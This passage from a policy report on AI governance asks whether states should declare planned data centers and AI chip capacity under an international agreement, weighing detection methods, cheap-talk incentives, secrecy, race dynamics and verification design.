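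Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state actively concealing a site could keep 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents from being noticed, although they think the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They consider this estimate very uncertain, partly because intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers. Even 10,000 H100s could pass the EU AI Act's training threshold in about a month.

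Other proposals combine several kinds of evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) points out that power lines to very large industrial sites are visible even in free satellite images, and that governments could share electricity data more readily than most intelligence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) would add suppliers' records and inspections of suspicious buildings. Inspections would help determine whether a data center contains AI chips at all, which satellites are unlikely to show. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that infrared images can suggest that a site is running, but that visible images probably can't distinguish AI from other computing.

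Outsiders can also use sales records to trace AI chips to the companies that own them. Researchers have done this for 15.7 million of the about 20.2 million chips produced. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Most of those may belong to small companies that nobody has identified, so the number is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

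The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. It estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips under a joint agreement, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a related estimate that China, starting a year before such a deal, could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence", assuming both governments were competent. The group's members had different intuitions about how much China could divert and describe their uncertainty as substantial.

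A small percentage can still be a lot of computing. 1.4% of 20.2 million chips is about 280,000 chips, more than three times Horinger's current capacity.

### What a declaration could add

A declaration would mostly add details for large sites in open countries over the next one to three years. Outsiders can often learn a site's location, builder, construction stage and approximate power. They are less likely to know the chip type or the tenant. Epoch AI often can't determine who uses a data center, or how much of it they use, because rental agreements are secret. A state could declare the expected tenant, but the tenant might change before the building opened.

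A complete list of data centers would be more valuable. In *There's an awful lot we don't know about data centers*, Yglesias (2026) couldn't find out how many data centers companies built in 2025 compared with earlier years, even in the United States. A declaration could give regional totals that include sites too small for outsiders to track. The federal government would first have to collect those figures, and verifiers would struggle to check them.

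A declaration could also help distinguish among the many projects that haven't started. Davis (2026), summarising an analysis in the Washington Post, reports nearly 100 very large American data centers in operation, 120 under construction and 460 planned. Outsiders can watch the 120 being built. It would be useful to know which of the 460 planned centers have permits, money and power, although a good analyst could find some of this in public records.

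Declarations could help more where public records are poor. Researchers can still find a good deal abroad, and *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 775 data centers outside the United States. But in a country that publishes no permits, outsiders may learn about a site only when builders clear the land. A declaration two years earlier would give the verifier time to prepare for inspections.

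Neither satellite images nor a declared plan would show what a developer does with the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs information about cloud customers to know how China uses its computing power. A data center that serves chatbot users today could train a new model next month without changing the building.

Outsiders can observe little construction for data centers planned more than about three years ahead. Epoch AI generally includes a planned site only after work has started, which limits most of its projections to two or three years. In one of its most distant projections, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* estimated in September 2026 that a site under construction would have 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, more than four times as many as the largest data center today. But the owner can still change its plans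 after construction begins, as OpenAI did when it pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

For later years, a verifier could learn from a declaration which projects a government or company had approved. One report suggests that Horinger could eventually have as many as 50 buildings, but in August 2026 the images showed only one new building under construction. The other buildings may be a firm plan, a local official's hope or a journalist's mistake. China could declare which of these is true, but outsiders would have no physical evidence to contradict it until builders started clearing more land.

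## Arguments over whether declared computing plans would help verifiers

Researchers who design ways to verify AI agreements mostly want states to declare chips and data centers that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals, which include work from RAND, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They sorted the proposed measures into 34 categories, and none of the categories is a declaration of planned capacity. Seven of the proposals include a registry of chip locations, six would track chip production and five would have users report what they run. The categories are broad enough that one could include a minor provision about plans, but plans are clearly not central to any of the proposals. The arguments for and against declaring compute plans therefore come mostly from nuclear practice, economic theory and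 evidence on how well people can predict construction.

### What current proposals would have states declare

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, describes a framework in which companies that own or use thousands of AI chips would confidentially declare their large clusters and what they had run on them. The verifier would check that these declarations were accurate and complete.

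MIRI's draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more specific. Within 120 days, each state would submit a register of every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, giving the location, the type and number of chips, and how they are connected. Each state would update its register at least every 90 days. States would also declare some near-term plans, giving 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and reporting any training run of more than 10²² operations before it began.

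Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, starts in a similar way. Gan (2026) writes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that under the plan each side would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes relying on inspections, cloud companies' records and data from chips, all of which concern capacity that already exists.

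Governments have not committed to declaring their computing plans. In September 2026 the United States proposed an AI incident alert system to China and kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that within a week the two countries had agreed on a channel for AI incidents. In the official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both countries also promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, but neither promises to declare any computing capacity. The American think tank IFP wants Washington to use these talks to prepare verification measures.

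The proposals may omit plans because their designers expect to track chips instead. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if a verifier follows every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, it has to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement begins. A plan would add little to such a system. It would add more while tracking was incomplete, as it probably would be in the first few years of any agreement.

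One provision of MIRI's draft treaty would be hard to apply without declared plans. It would let the treaty's governing council cap the yearly production of AI chips, while leaving room to replace old chips and expand modestly. To choose a sensible cap, the council would presumably want to know what the parties intended to build.

### A plan that later facts can contradict

The main argument for declaring compute plans is that a state must commit to an account of where its data centers will be, which verifiers can later check against satellite images, chip shipments or electricity records. This extends the IAEA's consistency analysis to data centers. How strongly a contradiction suggests concealment depends on how often honest states produce one.

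Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 1% chance that a state is cheating. It finds a large data center and looks for the site in the state's plan. If the state is cheating, there is a 95% chance that the site is missing from the plan. If the state is honest, the chance is 5%, because developers sometimes choose a new site after the government has sent its declaration. When the site turns out to be missing, Bayes' rule gives:

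chance of cheating = (0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 16%

The state is still probably honest, but the verifier has good reason to ask about the site. If plans are so vague that honest states leave 80% of their sites unlisted, the same discovery raises the chance of cheating only from 1% to 1.2%.

A careful cheat would not leave its covert sites out. It could list most of them as ordinary commercial data centers, so that only 20% were missing from the plan:

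| Sites that honest states leave unlisted | Covert sites that cheats leave unlisted | Chance of cheating once the verifier finds an unlisted site |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 16% |
| 80% | 95% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 20% | 4% |

To get the lower figure, the careful cheat gives the verifier the addresses of most of its covert sites. That helps the verifier if inspectors may visit the sites and can tell what the chips are doing. If the agreement doesn't give inspectors the right to visit, the cheat can list a covert site at little risk.

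Even a 16% chance of cheating is not enough to accuse a government, but more evidence could raise it. Suppose the verifier then learned that a shipment of chips had gone missing, and that this too was 19 times as likely in a cheating state as in an honest one. The chance of cheating would rise to about 78% if the two findings were independent. But a disorganised ministry might lose track of a building and the chips inside it for the same reason, in which case the second finding would add much less.

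Nobody knows the real percentages. If states updated their lists once a year, honest omissions could easily exceed 5%, because developers can choose a site and start building between updates.

Plans would also help an inspectorate decide how many people to hire. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection of data centers as feasible today but labour-intensive.

Future capacity could also determine how long an agreement lasts. Gan models a pause in frontier AI development between a leading country and one that is six months behind. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause had lasted, the faster the follower could catch up if it secretly resumed development. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. As the pause continued, the leader would have less time to respond, and preventing cheating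 would take more monitoring. If compute doubled every six months, the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth after about 19 months. If compute doubled only once a year, the same equations imply that this would take more than three years.

Gan's inputs are illustrative, so the dates mean little by themselves. But if the general result is right, each party needs to know how fast the other intends to build, even if neither is cheating. If both declared their plans honestly, they could anticipate the problem and negotiate a slower build-up or better monitoring.

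### When talk is cheap

A state that wants to hide something can lie in its plan. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such statements can convey. If the speaker and the listener want the same thing, the speaker can be exact and be believed. As their interests diverge, the speaker can credibly state only increasingly broad categories, and eventually the listener can't believe anything the speaker says.

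To apply their model to a compute plan, suppose a state will build anywhere from 0 to 10 gigawatts, with every amount equally likely. The verifier wants the most accurate estimate possible, while the state wants that estimate to be half a gigawatt too low. If the verifier believed exact figures, the state would declare half a gigawatt less than it planned to build. The verifier would learn to add the half gigawatt back, the state would subtract more, and exact figures would stop being informative.

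At best, the state can credibly report which of three ranges its plan falls in: below 5.3 gigawatts, 5.3 to 8.7, or above 8.7. A state planning 9 gigawatts wants the verifier to estimate 8.5. It would report the top range, which leads to an estimate of about 9.3, because the middle range would lead to an estimate of 7, which is further from 8.5. If the state wanted the estimate to be at least 2.5 gigawatts too low, no statement would be credible.

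A government with a secret programme probably belongs in that last group, since it wants the verifier's estimate to be as low as possible. A government that only wants to protect its companies may have less reason to distort its plan. The model suggests that even it would give broad answers, so a vague plan is weak evidence of bad intentions.

The reply is that a compute plan doesn't have to be cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel's result depends on the listener never learning the truth and the speaker never being penalised for lying. A verifier can compare next year's entries with what developers build, and an agreement can penalise a state that departs from them without notice. But this reply works only for the first few years of a plan, because a state that lies about year eight can change the entry in year five, before anyone could prove it wrong.

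Outside checks are needed whether or not governments declare their computing plans. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, notes that self-reporting by AI developers does not replace external oversight, and the same is surely true of self-reporting by governments.

### Companies hold the plans

Even an honest government can declare only what it knows, and companies make most of the decisions about AI compute. The RAND paper would therefore make the companies that own or use large clusters responsible for declaring. MIRI's draft treaty would leave large data centers in private hands but make each state responsible for everything on its territory. MIRI points out that governments have bound their companies to treaties before. The United States passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American firms, and amended its Clean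 Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals.

Those precedents show that a government can force companies to report. They offer less assurance that it can get reliable plans, because no law can make a company report a decision it hasn't made. A developer still considering four sites when the government asks would truthfully list all four, which creates the same risk of overcounting as duplicate requests for grid connections.

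Private ownership also makes it harder to tell who lied. If a developer concealed a site from its own government, the national plan would be false without any official knowing. A government with a secret project could falsely claim that this had happened. The RAND paper suggests requiring host governments to report violations of any kind. A government can usually detect a violation on its own territory before foreigners do, so its failure to report one suggests that it is complicit.

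A standard of reasonable knowledge, applied to declared plans, would require a government to correct its declaration once it could reasonably have known about a new site. Failing to declare an old warehouse that a developer had quietly fitted out would be little evidence that the government was hiding something, but a claim not to have known about a site with its own substation and several thousand construction workers would be hard to believe.

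Private ownership could make a false plan for a data center harder to keep secret, because staff at the developer, the utility and the contractors may all know about the site. RAND's authors include whistleblower programs among their six main approaches to verification, partly because they need no new technology. An employee who knew of an unlisted data center could show specifically where the plan was false. However, they warn that the method depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are, and in an authoritarian state the risks of speaking up would be severe.

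### Why ten years is too long for computing

The nuclear form covers ten years because nuclear projects take about that long. Computing capacity can grow so fast that small disagreements about the growth rate become enormous over the same period:

| Growth each year | After two years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 2.6 times as much | 110 times as much |
| 2 times | 4 times as much | 1,024 times as much |

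Two honest officials could disagree about whether capacity will grow by 60% or 100% a year. Their forecasts would differ by a factor of about 1.6 after two years and more than nine after ten. If compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow sixteenfold in two years and about a millionfold in ten. Nobody could sensibly declare a millionfold increase, because shortages of chips or electricity would probably slow the growth long before then.

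Progress in software adds to the problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of nine in two years and about 59,000 in ten. A data center too small to list in today's plan could therefore be important by the plan's final year. MIRI's treaty would restrict the research that drives this trend, but a weaker agreement might not.

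A long horizon still makes sense for things that take a long time to build and last for many years. MIRI's treaty restricts chip-making equipment more tightly than chips, because most AI chips are useful for only a few years while a factory can keep producing new ones. MIRI particularly fears that a state might join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. A ten-year plan for chip factories would address this concern more directly than one for data centers. It would also be closer to the nuclear declarations, in which the most sensitive entries are plants that produce material rather than places that use it.

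### Secrets and races

A declared computing plan can be useful to rivals as well as verifiers. If a developer's intended site became public, landowners could raise their prices and competitors could apply for the same grid capacity. An enemy could use the declared locations to choose targets for sabotage or bombing.

The RAND paper considers the last danger for declarations of existing clusters. It argues that such lists are much less sensitive than declarations of what the chips are doing, which would include model weights and training code. It also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite the military value of that information. This is a fair reply for governments, but it is less helpful for companies, because a competitor gains more from learning of a planned data center than from learning the address of one that anyone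 can see.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues consider the conflict between transparency and security the central political problem for some AI agreements. According to Gan, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that this conflict explains why arms control is so rare. A state may refuse a deal it would otherwise want because revealing enough to prove compliance would also weaken its security.

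Cryptography could reduce how much of its plan a state has to reveal. The state could write the plan and give the verifier only a digital fingerprint of each entry, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. If the verifier later found a data center, the state would reveal the matching entry, and the verifier could use the fingerprint to confirm that the entry was there from the start. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposed a similar scheme for nuclear weapons.

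A sealed plan would still prevent the state from changing its story afterwards, which is the main benefit of a declaration. It would not help inspectors prepare, because they couldn't read it. A state could also seal thousands of entries, one for every plausible site, and later reveal only the convenient ones, so the agreement would have to limit the number of entries.

Another worry is that plans could start or speed up a race. Germany's navy laws before the First World War, which were published plans for building battleships, show how this can happen. In 1908 Germany committed to starting four large warships a year. That winter, British officials learned that German yards had received some orders ahead of schedule, and concluded that Germany might have 17 or more modern battleships by 1912 instead of the 13 it had announced. Britain ordered eight new ships in a single year. But Germany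 had placed the early orders partly to get better prices, and it finished 1912 with 13.

Germany's published shipbuilding plan worked in a sense, because it allowed the British to notice a real departure from it. But comparing the plan with the actual building led to a false alarm, because nobody could inspect the yards and Britain didn't trust Germany's explanation. A compute plan could cause a similar scare if a developer started building six months early and the verifier had no way to settle the matter.

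But secrecy can also intensify a race. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting about production. By late 1961 American satellites had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles. Americans would probably not have believed a Soviet declaration alone. The United States went on to build about a thousand missiles anyway, so better information doesn't always stop a race.

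An honest plan can also alarm the other side. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If China declared that it would match American computing capacity within three years, the United States might leave a pause early, or it might negotiate a limit while it was still ahead. In another theoretical model, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. But those teams had no agreement to protect, so the result may not apply to states that exchange plans as part of one.

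NIPP (2026), a paper from an American defence think tank, rejects the whole approach of counting and capping AI as if it were a class of weapons. It calls this a category error, because AI is a general-purpose technology and states are really competing over industrial inputs such as chips, factories and talent. If so, a compute plan would reveal a state's position in the contest it most wants to win, and governments would have strong reasons to refuse to declare one or to lie about it. But counting chips could still be useful, because a limit on very large training runs would depend on knowing who has enough chips for such a run, whatever else those chips are used for.

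### Changes that would make a plan more useful

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governments can turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that someone can check. A declaration that a developer will install 300 megawatts of AI chips outside a named town by March is such a claim, unlike a promise to expand computing in line with economic needs. Several changes to the nuclear model would push states towards making more specific declarations.

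A horizon of two or three years is the easiest to justify because it would cover most of the period in which a forecast of computing capacity is informative. States could keep a ten-year horizon for chip factories and power stations. The shorter horizon would give verifiers less early warning, since developers would already be preparing many of the listed sites.

Entries for individual sites would help more than national totals. Suppose a state declares that it will have 20 gigawatts, and honest forecasts are often wrong by a quarter. A secret one-gigawatt site would fall within the margin of error, but verifiers could check whether it was on a list of sites. The list would need a high threshold, perhaps 100 megawatts. MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s is about 22 kilowatts, and no government could predict where every cluster of that size will be in two years. *Domestic frontier AI regulation,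 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would similarly limit inspections to the largest clusters, partly to protect trade secrets.

A state could evade a high threshold by spreading chips across many smaller buildings. A chip registry would help close this gap, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking the chips themselves instead of hoping to detect rogue data centers.

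States should also have to add a new site before developers install any chips there, as the chemical treaty requires for newly planned activities. In the probability example, if prompt updates cut the share of sites that honest states leave unlisted from 5% to 1%, the probability that an unlisted site points to cheating would rise from 4% to 17%, even against a careful cheat who lists 80% of its covert sites. This would help the verifier about as much as if cheats left four or five times as large a share of their covert sites unlisted.

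For totals, a range is better than a single number. If a state forecasts 4 gigawatts and developers build 5, the two sides can argue about whether the difference is serious, but 5 is clearly outside a forecast of 3 to 4.5. A cautious government would try to give a range of 1 to 20, so the agreement would have to limit the width. The growth rates in the table above suggest limiting the top figure to about 1.6 times the bottom one for forecasts two years ahead. The same reasoning would permit a ten-year range of 5 to 46 gigawatts, which is so wide that almost no outcome would fall outside it.

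When developers build something outside the plan, the state should have to explain why and offer evidence, such as a cancelled contract or a utility's records. Similarly, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes closer scrutiny when chips' computing patterns don't match declared workloads. Under the RAND paper's approach, a verifier with ambiguous evidence could ask for clarification, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the cluster.

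Asking a country to explain departures from its declared plan works only if departures are uncommon. If a country had 200 large sites and its plan omitted 5% of them, verifiers would have ten explanations to examine. At 80% they would have 160, and both sides would soon treat the explanations as a formality.

Finally, companies could report their plans every quarter to a national authority, which would compile the declaration from these reports, with penalties for knowingly false answers. This would do more than any change of wording to make honest plans accurate, but it would be the hardest change to get through a legislature. The six powers got an exact plan from Iran because one state body ran its enrichment programme and they had sanctions relief to offer. An American president who wanted the same from Amazon, Google and Microsoft would need a new law, and the companies would want to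 know what China was giving in return.
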